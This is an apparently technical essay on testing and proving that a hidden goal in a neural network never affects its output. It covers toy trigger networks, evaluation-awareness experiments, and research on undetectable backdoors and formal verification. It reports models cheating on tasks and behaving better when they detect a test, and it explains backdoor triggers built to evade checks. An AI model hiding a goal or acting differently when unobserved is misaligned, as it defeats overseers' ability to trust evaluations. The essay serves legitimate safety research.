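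*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) identifies the inputs on which an explanation holds by sorting inputs into groups within which nearly all swaps have the predicted effect. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(p and q) or r", with p, q and r each true half the time. One site seemed to carry the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 78%. When they sorted the inputs, swaps worked well within two groups but not between them. "p and q" was true in one group and false in the other, where the final answer was therefore r. This suggests that the site carries only r, which would be enough to give an accuracy of about 81%. They then trained a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, so a researcher can tell in advance whether to rely on the explanation.

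To detect anomalies, a researcher fits an explanation to normal inputs and raises an alarm when it fails on a new one. Too strict a test can prevent the alarm, because if the explanation has to include a mechanism that is redundant or inactive on normal inputs, it may still hold when that mechanism takes over. The local test is a better choice because it allows the explanation to leave such mechanisms out. It also takes little computation. Once the map is available, the work grows in proportion to the size of the explanation, while scrubbing may have to visit a component once for every path through it. Whichever test the researcher uses, each input must be scored separately, because an average over many inputs can hide an anomalous one.

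## Testing the claim that a goal never influences the output

The statement "this goal never influences the output" contains two claims. The content claim is that some component represents the goal, and the noninterference claim is that changing this component can never change the output. A researcher has to support both, because the noninterference claim is true of any neuron whose value no later component uses, whether or not it represents the goal.

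The two claims are also hard to test together. An interchange intervention tests what a component carries by swapping it and checking whether the output changes. If the goal has no influence on the output, swapping the component that carries it changes nothing, and the same is true of an idle component, so the test can't tell them apart. Researchers can instead use a probe to show that information about the goal is present, measure the swap's effect on a later component, or use prompts on which the goal is supposed to matter. For instance, a developer may accept that a model thinks about grades when a teacher asks for help with marking, and claim only that such thoughts never affect its medical advice. Swaps on the marking prompts can then show what the component carries, and swaps on the medical prompts can test for noninterference.

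This works only if the component represents the same thing in both settings, and it may not. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering vector at the same strength while a model answered a questionnaire and while it performed a risk-taking task. Across four open-weight models, nine ways of finding the vector, two tasks and two questionnaires, they found that what a model said about its risk-taking and what it did depended on largely separate directions. A researcher might therefore find a "risk-taking" direction from a model's descriptions of itself, correctly conclude that it has no effect on the model's choices, and miss a different direction that does.

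### Writing "never" as a formula

Let N(x) be the network's output on input x, and N(x, c ← v) its output on the same input when a researcher sets component c to the value v. Then c never influences the output if

for every x in X and every v in V: N(x, c ← v) = N(x)

where X is the set of inputs that the claim covers and V is the set of values that c can take.

The term "noninterference" comes from computer security. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan et al., 2023) restates the classical definition, which divides a program's memory into a public part and a secret part. The program satisfies noninterference if any two runs that start with the same public part also end with the same public part, even if their secrets differ. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) defines the same property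 for neural networks by dividing the inputs into public and secret inputs. The formula above becomes Wurm's condition if we disconnect c from the components that compute it and treat its value as another secret input.

In security, someone has usually labelled the secrets in advance. To protect certain training documents, Tiwari and colleagues train a separate module on each group of documents and run only the modules that a user may access, so the other documents can't affect the answer. A developer can't do this with a goal that a model learned by itself, because ordinary training doesn't confine the goal to a separate module.

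Exact equality is also too strict for most trained networks. Wurm points out that if a secret correlates with anything in the training data, the output will depend on it at least slightly, usually by too little to matter. A more useful claim is that the change never exceeds some tolerance ε, but small changes add up over a language model's response. Suppose a replacement moves 0.1% of the probability to different tokens at every step. Over 1,000 tokens, the original and changed responses could differ somewhere in up to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of pairs of runs, even if both runs in each pair make the same random choices wherever possible. The researcher therefore has to say whether the tolerance applies to each token or to the whole response.

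### A goal that needs a trigger

A very small network shows how a goal can pass many tests and still affect the output. It has three signals, each 0 or 1: a request r, a goal signal g and a trigger t. Its output is

r + ReLU(g + t − 1)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. We can think of g as the model's wish to please a grader, and of t as a sign that someone will grade the answer. The second term is 1 if g and t are both 1, and 0 in all other cases.

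Suppose the goal is active, so g is 1. Ablating the goal by setting g to 0 leaves the output at r if t is 0, but lowers it from r + 1 to r if t is 1. So the noninterference claim is true if X contains only inputs without the trigger, and false otherwise. Wurm uses the same kind of gate in a fairness proof to build a network whose answer depends on a protected attribute only under a special condition.

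Ablation also misses the effect when the goal is inactive. If g is already 0, setting it to 0 changes nothing, even with the trigger present. The formula covers this case because V includes 1, and setting g to 1 raises the output.

The choice of V can decide the result. With t at 0, the output is the same for g = 0 and g = 1, but g = 2 gives r + ReLU(1) = r + 1. The claim therefore fails if V includes every number, even though g never takes the value 2. V is too narrow if it includes only values that c can take on the prompt being tested. A network without randomness computes exactly one value of c for each prompt, so N(x, c ← v) would always equal N(x) and the claim would be true of every component. A sensible compromise is to use the values that c takes on other prompts, as interchange interventions do, although these can activate the hidden pathways described earlier.

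### Copies and routes that cancel

The next network carries the goal in two identical signals, g₁ and g₂:

r + ReLU(max(g₁, g₂) + t − 1)

In a third network, g feeds two components whose contributions cancel:

r + ReLU(g + t − 1) − ReLU(g + t − 1)

With the trigger present, interventions change the outputs of the three networks as follows:

| Intervention, with t = 1 | One goal signal | Two copies | Two cancelling routes |
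|---|---|---|---|
| Change g, or one copy, from 1 to 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change g, or one copy, from 0 to 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Change both copies from 1 to 0 | Not applicable | −1 | Not applicable |
| Change g from 1 to 0 on one route only | −1 | 0 | −1 or +1 |

If a model has two copies of the goal, ablating either one doesn't change the output because the other is enough, much as with the backup heads in GPT-2. Edge interventions don't help, because each copy has only one receiver. Ablating both copies, or an earlier component that supplies both, reveals the effect. An interchange intervention on a single copy also reveals it if the goal is inactive on the reference input and active on the counterfactual input.

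If a goal is stored in two copies, trying every value of each copy will reveal its influence. If the goal matters, the output must differ between the states (0, 0) and (1, 1). The output in the mixed state (1, 0) can't equal both of these, so changing a single copy must change the output from at least one of those states. If the output instead follows the majority of three copies, changing one copy at a time can miss the influence completely, because changing one of three matching copies never changes the majority. The noninterference claim then has to cover all three copies at once. This makes the content claim harder, because the researcher has to show that the identified components carry the goal and that no others do.

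Node interventions can't detect the effect of the cancelling routes, whatever value the researcher chooses. An edge intervention can, because it changes the input to only one receiver. Path patching can also detect the effect, but only if the researcher's hypothesis treats one route as important and the other as unimportant. If it treats both as unimportant, both routes receive the same counterfactual value and still cancel. Causal abstraction can give either answer, depending on the algorithm. An algorithm that returns r and has an unused goal variable is a perfect abstraction of this network, provided the alignment map ignores the two cancelling components. If the map includes them, the algorithm must also include their opposing effects.

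Cancellation may depend on conditions that no one has varied. Suppose the second route also needs a signal s, which is 1 on every tested prompt:

r + ReLU(g + t − 1) − ReLU(g + t + s − 2)

The two terms cancel when s is 1, but on a prompt where s is 0, the last term is always 0 and the goal has its full effect. In the digit-recognition network described earlier, one neuron's strong positive and negative routes nearly cancelled, which suggests that trained networks contain such arrangements.

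### Four readings of the claim

These examples show that "never influences" can mean at least four things:

| Reading | What has to hold | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on average | The changes in the output add up to zero over the tested inputs | Node interventions on a sample |
| No net effect on any input | The output stays the same for every input and every value of g | Node interventions, or a proof that covers every case |
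| No effect along any route | The output stays the same when a new value of g travels along any set of paths | Path interventions |
| No effect except through a permitted route | The output stays the same when a new value of g travels along every other path | Path interventions, or edge interventions if the routes share no components |

A goal can have no effect on average and still affect every answer. Consider the output

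r + ReLU(g + t − 1) − ReLU(g − t)

When g is 1, the goal adds 1 to the output if t is 1 and subtracts 1 if t is 0. If both values of t are equally common, ablating g changes every output but leaves the average output unchanged. A developer who only compares a model's benchmark score before and after an ablation could easily miss these changes. Averaging the size of each change, as in path patching, would reveal them.

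If a goal has no effect along any set of paths, it has no net effect, because one such set contains all the paths. The network with cancelling paths shows that the reverse is false. If nobody changes the model, a developer only needs to know that the goal has no net effect on any prompt the model will receive. If someone might later fine-tune, prune or steer the model, the developer also needs to know about opposing paths, because any of these changes could weaken one without weakening the other.

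The claim about a permitted route is different, because it allows some influence. A developer might want a model to tell the user when it has a goal that conflicts with the request, but not to act on that goal in any other way. We can add a disclosure component d, which equals g, to the first network:

r + d + ReLU(g + t − 1)

To test the claim, a researcher changes g in the last term but holds d at its original value. With g at 1 and the trigger present, this lowers the output by 1, so the claim is false. An ordinary ablation of g would lower the output by 2 without separating the permitted effect from the forbidden one. The effect along a permitted route could also cancel the effect along a forbidden one, so a model can pass the test for net effects but fail this one. If both routes pass through a shared component, the researcher needs a separate copy of that component for each route, as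 in path patching.

### What a run of tests without an effect establishes

Researchers usually test the claim on a sample. Let p be the share of cases in which replacing the component changes the output, where a case is a prompt together with a replacement value. The probability of seeing no change in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

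p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a researcher runs 3,000 tests and finds no effect, they can say with 95% confidence that the component matters in at most about 1 case in 1,000. A service with 10 million requests a day could still have up to about 10,000 affected answers daily. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests with no effect.

The limit applies only to cases drawn the same way as the tests. If the test prompts come from a benchmark that never includes the trigger, a larger sample from it doesn't help.

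The tests may also not be independent. If 3,000 prompts consist of 30 templates with 100 names each, and the effect depends only on the template, the researcher has 30 tests and a limit of about 1 in 10. Even with 3,000 independent tests, the limit doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 if the measure detects only half of the changes. The formula also doesn't apply if the researcher tests several components and reports only one that passed. Suppose 20 components each affect 1 case in 1,000. Each has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

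A researcher can also search deliberately for a prompt on which the component matters. Finding one refutes the claim, and a search is likely to work better than random sampling when triggers are rare. But a failed search doesn't put a limit on p, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find a trigger if one existed.

Tests are least informative when the trigger depends on whether the model detects a test. Suppose t is 1 only when the model classifies a situation as real. In every test the model detects, t is 0 and the goal has no effect, so running more such tests adds no information. But a researcher who can find t inside the network can set it to 1 during a test and then ablate g to see whether the output changes. Experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's detection that someone is testing it, are therefore relevant to claims about hidden goals.

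### Experiments on evaluation awareness

Anthropic has run experiments of this kind on its Claude models. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), a mechanistic interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said that simple activation steering worked better than more complicated methods in Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a two-step test from Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic looked in the activations for awareness that the model had not put into words, then suppressed these representations and checked whether the model behaved differently.

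A change in behaviour after such an intervention is evidence that the model's good conduct in tests partly depends on recognising them, as long as random changes of the same size don't have the same effect. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may act the same way whether or not it recognises a test, the vector may have missed part of the awareness, or another component may carry a copy of it. The model may also have a goal that needs a second trigger.

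To suppress a representation, researchers first have to find it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with this tool did better than those using the baseline methods, and could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data.

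This is useful for finding candidates, but the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. A fluent sentence about being in a test is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence for the content claim, which is presumably why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their cases with independent methods. A researcher could also remove the mention of a test from a description, use the second model to turn the edited text back into an activation, insert it into the model under study, and see whether that model's behaviour changes.

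Anthropic has also counted how often awareness of a test seems to affect a model's choices. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator used interpretability tools to read the model's internal state, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected awareness of a test to a particular choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 had such a score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

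This criticism is fair. A judge who sees thoughts about a test just before a choice can't tell whether the model would have chosen differently without them. Cheema wants to know whether behaviour stays the same whatever the model believes about being tested. This is noninterference, with awareness in place of the goal. Measuring it requires interventions, but the 43% comes from readings alone.

Researchers have also tried changing the prompt instead of the activations. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where the models worked on long tasks and ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially,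 in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

This result also matters for interventions inside the model. If the output depends on the model's representation of what a test measures, suppressing a direction for "this is a test" may leave that representation unchanged. The researcher would see no effect and could wrongly conclude that test awareness doesn't affect the output.

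A smaller experiment suggests that the answer can change from one model to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative LessWrong post, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and added a line to the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but for the older Fable 5.1 the share fell only from 57% to 53%. Someone who tested only Fable 5.1 might have concluded that such knowledge hardly matters, which would be badly wrong for Fable 5.2.

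These experiments change or measure only t, the model's belief about its situation, so none of them tests the complete claim about a goal. A full test would also require researchers to find g and change it while t is on. Changing the prompt is less precise than changing one component, because an added sentence affects everything the model computes afterwards.

### How much such evidence can support

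Developers already make broader claims than these experiments alone could establish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that unknown severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on four arguments: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how it trained the models, and its alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

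METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their fairly light review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but no redactions were necessary, and METR kept its conclusions.

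An earlier review reached a similar position. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 included the claim that the model had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk was very low but not negligible. It worried that evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment assessment, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, which is not a test of the model's goals.

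Developers can now discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, only by trying it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Nanda made a more modest case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He praised probes as a simple method that works and argued for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

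Combining tests gives stronger evidence against a hidden goal when the tests fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal, and we have a test that would detect such a goal 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4.3%. Passing a second, equally good test that fails for unrelated reasons lowers it to about 1.7%. But if the second test misses exactly the same goals as the first, the chance stays at 4.3%. Interpretability is therefore most valuable where its errors differ from those of ordinary behavioural tests, for example when it detects that a model is aware of being tested but has not said so. If the goal becomes inactive when the model recognises a test, both kinds of test may miss it.

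A sceptic can argue that no such series of tests can show that a hidden goal is absent, because the goal could be in whatever part of the model remains unexplained. Ruling it out seems to require nearly complete understanding, and Nanda has moved his team away from pursuing that and towards problems on which it can check its progress. Current explanations leave a lot unexplained. The best path hypothesis about two induction heads, described earlier, left a loss of about 0.19 per token unexplained in a model with only two layers. A goal that changed the loss by 5 on one token in 1,000 would change the average by 0.005, less than 1/35 of that unexplained loss.

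Tests can't prove that a goal "never" influences the output, as the sceptical argument holds, but they are still useful. A developer can report that replacing certain components didn't change the output on 3,000 prompts sampled from real use, and that this held after steering the model away from thinking it was being tested. An outside reviewer can check this claim and look for counterexamples. The reviewer can also see what remains untested, including any other components that carry the goal, triggers that the sample missed, and later versions of the model.

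## Proving a claim for every input

No sample of prompts can show that a goal never influences the output, but a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Neural network verification is the search for such proofs. The researcher specifies a network, a set of allowed inputs and an unwanted kind of output. A program called a verifier either finds an allowed input that gives an unwanted output or proves that none exists.

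The simplest method computes with ranges instead of single numbers. In the first toy network, f₀ doubles the input x, A is f₀ + x, and f₁ is the amount by which A exceeds 5. If x is between 1 and 1.6, then f₀ is between 2 and 3.2, and A is between 3 and 4.8. A never exceeds 5, so f₁ is 0 for every input in the range.

Ranges ignore how values depend on each other. In the network where the goal g has two cancelling routes, the output is

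r + ReLU(g + t − 1) − ReLU(g + t − 1)

If t is 1 and g can be anything from 0 to 1, each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1. Range arithmetic therefore shows only that their difference lies between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer, because both terms are 0 where the ReLUs are inactive, and both equal g + t − 1 where they are active. Checking every case works for any network built from ReLUs, but 100 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive. Practical verifiers compute bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose, but they may still run out of time without an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that compares verifiers' speed and the size of the problems they can handle.

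### Circuits that stay faithful over a region

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to find circuits. Let f_G(x) be the full network's output on x, and f_C(x | α) the output when every component outside the circuit C has the values α. A circuit is *input-robust* over a region Z if

for every z in Z: ‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where α is fixed, for example at zero, and δ is the tolerance. It is *patching-robust* if, for each reference input x on a list,

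for every α in H(Z): ‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ

where H(Z) contains every combination of values that the removed components take on some input in Z.

The same circuit can satisfy one definition and fail the other. Suppose the circuit leaves out only f₁. With f₁ fixed at 0, the circuit is exactly right for every x from 1 to 1.6, so it is input-robust over that region even with a tolerance of 0. For patching-robustness, take 1 as the reference input and let Z run from 1 to 3. Then f₁ can take any value from 0 to 4, which can raise the output from 3 to as much as 7, so the circuit is patching-robust only if the tolerance is at least 4.

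Verifiers normally check one network, but these definitions compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input-robustness, both halves receive the same input, the copy has constants in place of the removed components, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. For patching-robustness, the copy runs on the reference input x, while the full network runs on a variable input z and supplies the values of the removed components. The verifier then checks that no z in the region moves the copy's output too far from the normal output on x.

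To find a circuit, the search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the property. Hadad and colleagues compared the results with circuits from the same search using ordinary tests. The table shows how many of the ordinary circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region:

| Images | Input-robust, found with sampled inputs | Patching-robust, found with zero ablation | Patching-robust, found with mean ablation |
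|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

The proved circuits were about the same size as the others, which is more informative than their 100% scores because those are guaranteed by construction. On CIFAR-10, for example, input-robust circuits averaged 19.2 filters, compared with 16.5 for circuits found by sampling. But each input-robust circuit took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second, and its guarantee covers only small regions around a batch of images.

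Patching-robustness requires that the components outside the circuit not matter, whichever of the values reachable from the region they take. Resample ablation tries only some of the values they can take. If c stands for everything outside the circuit, the definition matches the earlier formula for "never influences", but with a tolerance. To apply it to a goal, a researcher would include every component in the circuit except those that carry the goal. The claim would still cover only the listed reference inputs, so a full proof would have to let x vary too.

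Even a proof of this kind doesn't single out one mechanism. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that combines six components with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component carries x₂, two carry x₁, two carry "x₁ XOR x₂", and the last is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂. The first component alone is a patching-robust circuit. A circuit made of one copy of x₁ and one copy of "x₁ XOR x₂" is also patching-robust, although it shares no components with the first. In both cases the removed components all take their values from a single input, so they cancel.

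If each removed component could take its value from a different input, only circuits that keep all five varying components would pass. Hadad and colleagues prove that when the set of replacement values includes such mixtures and the patching region contains the input region, a circuit that has both properties keeps them when components are added. Their search then ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed. However, this circuit may include components whose effects always cancel in normal use.

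### How hard the general problem is

Wurm proves that checking noninterference is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Here, the proof is a pair of inputs with the same public part but different outputs, which anyone can check by running the network twice. A "yes" answer may have no short proof. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, so a fast method that always solved it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

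The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Given m conditions on some true-or-false variables, Wurm builds a network that counts how many conditions hold, calls the count M, and outputs

ReLU(M − (m − 1))

This can reach 1 if some assignment meets every condition. Otherwise, it is 0 on every input. If all the inputs are secret, noninterference means the output never changes, so proving it requires proving that the puzzle has no solution. The gate ReLU(g + t − 1) from the previous section is the case with two conditions, g = 1 and t = 1. A puzzle with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments, and the goal might matter in only one of them.

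Allowing a tolerance doesn't move the problem to a harder class, because "no output changes by more than ε" is still a statement about all pairs of inputs, and a general lemma of Wurm's puts such statements in co-NP. Wurm also considers a looser property, which requires every output from one group of inputs to be close to some output from another group. This property has the form "for every … there is …", and the best upper bound Wurm proves on its complexity is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

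Searching for a backdoor also combines the two kinds of statement. The researcher asks whether *there is* a trigger that makes the network give an attacker's chosen answer *for every* input containing it. If the trigger consists of symbols from a finite alphabet, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above co-NP. Even checking one proposed trigger requires considering every input that contains it, just as checking a chess move requires considering every reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers, and each would need its own proof. Wurm shows that no scheme with a manageable number of ordinary verification queries can always settle the question, unless several complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same.

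Many backdoor detectors avoid this search by letting the trigger take any value between the allowed symbols. Wurm gives an example where this causes a false alarm. The trigger has one position, which can be 0 or 1, and neither value forces the target answer. But a value of ½ does, so a network without a backdoor appears to have one.

These results are about the hardest networks of each size, so a particular trained model may still be easy to check. For instance, if no later component uses the goal's value, the proof is immediate. A verifier can settle the three-signal trigger network by checking the two cases of its ReLU. Whether trained language models are closer to these examples or to the logic puzzles is an empirical question.

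### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two cryptographic constructions for networks that are deliberately hard to check. The first uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, to add a backdoor to any classifier. The key holder can then change almost any input slightly to get whatever answer they want. Without the key, someone who can only run the model can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ.

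The second construction is undetectable even to an inspector who has all the weights and training data. It works for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but tampers with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model.

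Undetectable backdoors limit what a verifier can do. Suppose an efficient program certifies only networks that are robust to small changes in the input. It must reject backdoored networks, on which a small change can flip any answer. Since it can't distinguish these from clean networks trained in the same way, it must also reject nearly all of the clean ones. The same reasoning applies to any property that the backdoor breaks.

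The second construction requires a dishonest trainer, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces undetectable goals. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that one common kind of backdoor can't be hidden this way. If the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by repeating the training procedure. In four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko compared two rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's recovery rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when recovering the rule was as hard as solving a cryptographic problem.

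This is mildly reassuring about triggers that a model learns from examples, but a developer looking for an unknown trigger has no labelled examples. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. Against such attackers, defence is easier than learning when both sides have limited computing power, but impossible if the models are rich enough for their workings to be hidden.

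*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a developer can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it or even looking at the model's weights. It may likewise be easier to change a model so that a goal can't affect its behavior than to prove that the goal never did.

### How far the proofs reach in language models

The most complete proof about a language-model circuit covers a very small task. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit that decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quote. It has three edges, running from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to one attention head, and from the head to the output. Over a list of 1,280 prompts, Somani proved four properties:

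- The circuit always makes the same choice as a simple reference program.
- Irrelevant changes to the text don't alter the choice.
- Removing any edge changes the choice on 640 of the prompts.
- Changing every coordinate of the final residual stream by up to 0.01 never alters the choice.

The first three could be checked by running each prompt. The last covers infinitely many internal states, and its proof is short because the final step of this network is linear. The largest safe change is

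radius = (score of the right quote − score of the wrong quote) / Σ|u_right − u_wrong|

where u_right and u_wrong are the weights that turn the residual stream into the two scores. The smallest radius on any prompt was 0.015. All four proofs together took 67 seconds.

To make this possible, Somani had to change the model. The model, about the size of GPT-2 small, already used attention and activation functions that are easy to verify. Somani removed layer normalization, replaced two attention heads with short symbolic programs, and retrained only the parts that read those programs' outputs. One of the two heads later proved unnecessary. Earlier attempts to find an exact circuit in the unmodified heads had come close but failed. On a similar task with brackets, one circuit was right on 255 of 256 new prompts, and a later one was right on all 512 prompts only because it included all 144 heads.

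The full model also has a backup route, since it still chose the right quote on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both program heads removed. The proof that every edge is necessary therefore applies only to the isolated circuit. Somani also reports that the circuit fails on an input outside the list.

Somani also wrote a program to describe another quote circuit and compared it with a small network that imitated the circuit. The program agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset, but a solver found a three-symbol input on which the program and the small network gave different answers.

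Other work proves weaker claims about an unmodified model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small, 0.1 and 0.10, which earlier researchers had classified as detecting repeated tokens. They asked whether each head's strongest attention target stays the same when every coordinate of the input embeddings changes slightly. For changes of up to 0.0005, they could prove this on all 60 prompts for head 0.10 but on only one prompt for head 0.1. Ordinary inspection had missed this difference. Even changes two to four times as large are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region contains no prompt except the original. For deeper layers, part of the bound comes from a sampled estimate multiplied by a safety factor, which is weaker than a full proof.

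Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose regions meant to cover paraphrases. They studied replacement networks, which stand in for part of a model and whose features are easier to label. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream, and a transcoder imitates an MLP. They call a replacement δ-equivalent to the original if

for every H in the region: ‖original(H) − replacement(H)‖∞ ≤ δ

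so that no coordinate differs by more than δ. As with the paired circuits, a verifier can bound the difference by treating the two as a single network.

Ladner and Althoff proved bounds, layer by layer, on how much a sparse autoencoder could differ from GPT-2's residual stream. In an early layer, the difference was typically at most 1 in every coordinate, but the bounds were much larger in later layers. Deliberate searches also found larger differences in those layers, so looseness in the verifier's bounds doesn't fully explain the increase. Retraining the autoencoder in layer 6 to make it easier to verify cut the proved bound by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only 2 or 3 of its top 20 features that the feature would stay in the top 20 under paraphrase.

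The other 17 or 18 features don't necessarily change, because a verifier can fail to prove a true claim. But many did change in direct tests on the original autoencoders. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, the worst layer in GPT-2 kept only about 8 or 9 of its top 20 features. Some of these changes may accurately reflect GPT-2's own fragility, since such replacements also changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

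The proofs also depend on samples at one step. Verifiers can't yet follow a set of paraphrases through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff ran a sample of them and used the smallest convex region containing the resulting activations. Another paraphrase's activations could fall outside that region. They propose proving that everything leaving one block of the model falls inside the region assumed for the next. At layer 6, however, their region was still about five times too small.

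A certificate that holds with high probability is a less demanding option. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats circuit discovery on randomly altered versions of a dataset and uses the results to certify which components would stay in the circuit after any limited edit to the data. The certified circuit is stable under such edits, but it may not describe the model correctly.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

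The verifiers above treat a network as a list of calculations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead ask whether understanding a model can make a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 140 trillion operations.

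The models work by attending much more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof based on this explanation only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst-case order. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that relies on more of the explanation takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

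These proofs assume the worst possible values for the unexplained parts, whereas optimal ablation uses the values that are best for performance. Gross and colleagues call the worst-case approach pessimal ablation. It gives a weak bound when an explanation leaves out something important. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses this to compare rival explanations of the same models, and prefers the one that yields shorter proofs of higher accuracy.

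Claims about larger models are harder to prove mainly because worst-case errors accumulate. Suppose each layer can double the error it receives and add 0.01 of its own. After 12 layers, the bound on the error is about 41, even if the actual errors mostly cancel. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the proofs with a crosscoder, a set of features trained to reconstruct many layers at once. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but too loose to guarantee anything about the full model.

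Unlike noninterference, a compact proof guarantees only average performance, though the average covers every possible input, not just a small region. A guaranteed accuracy of at least 95.3% allows errors on up to 4.7% of inputs, and a hidden goal could cause all of those errors.

### What a proof takes from its specification

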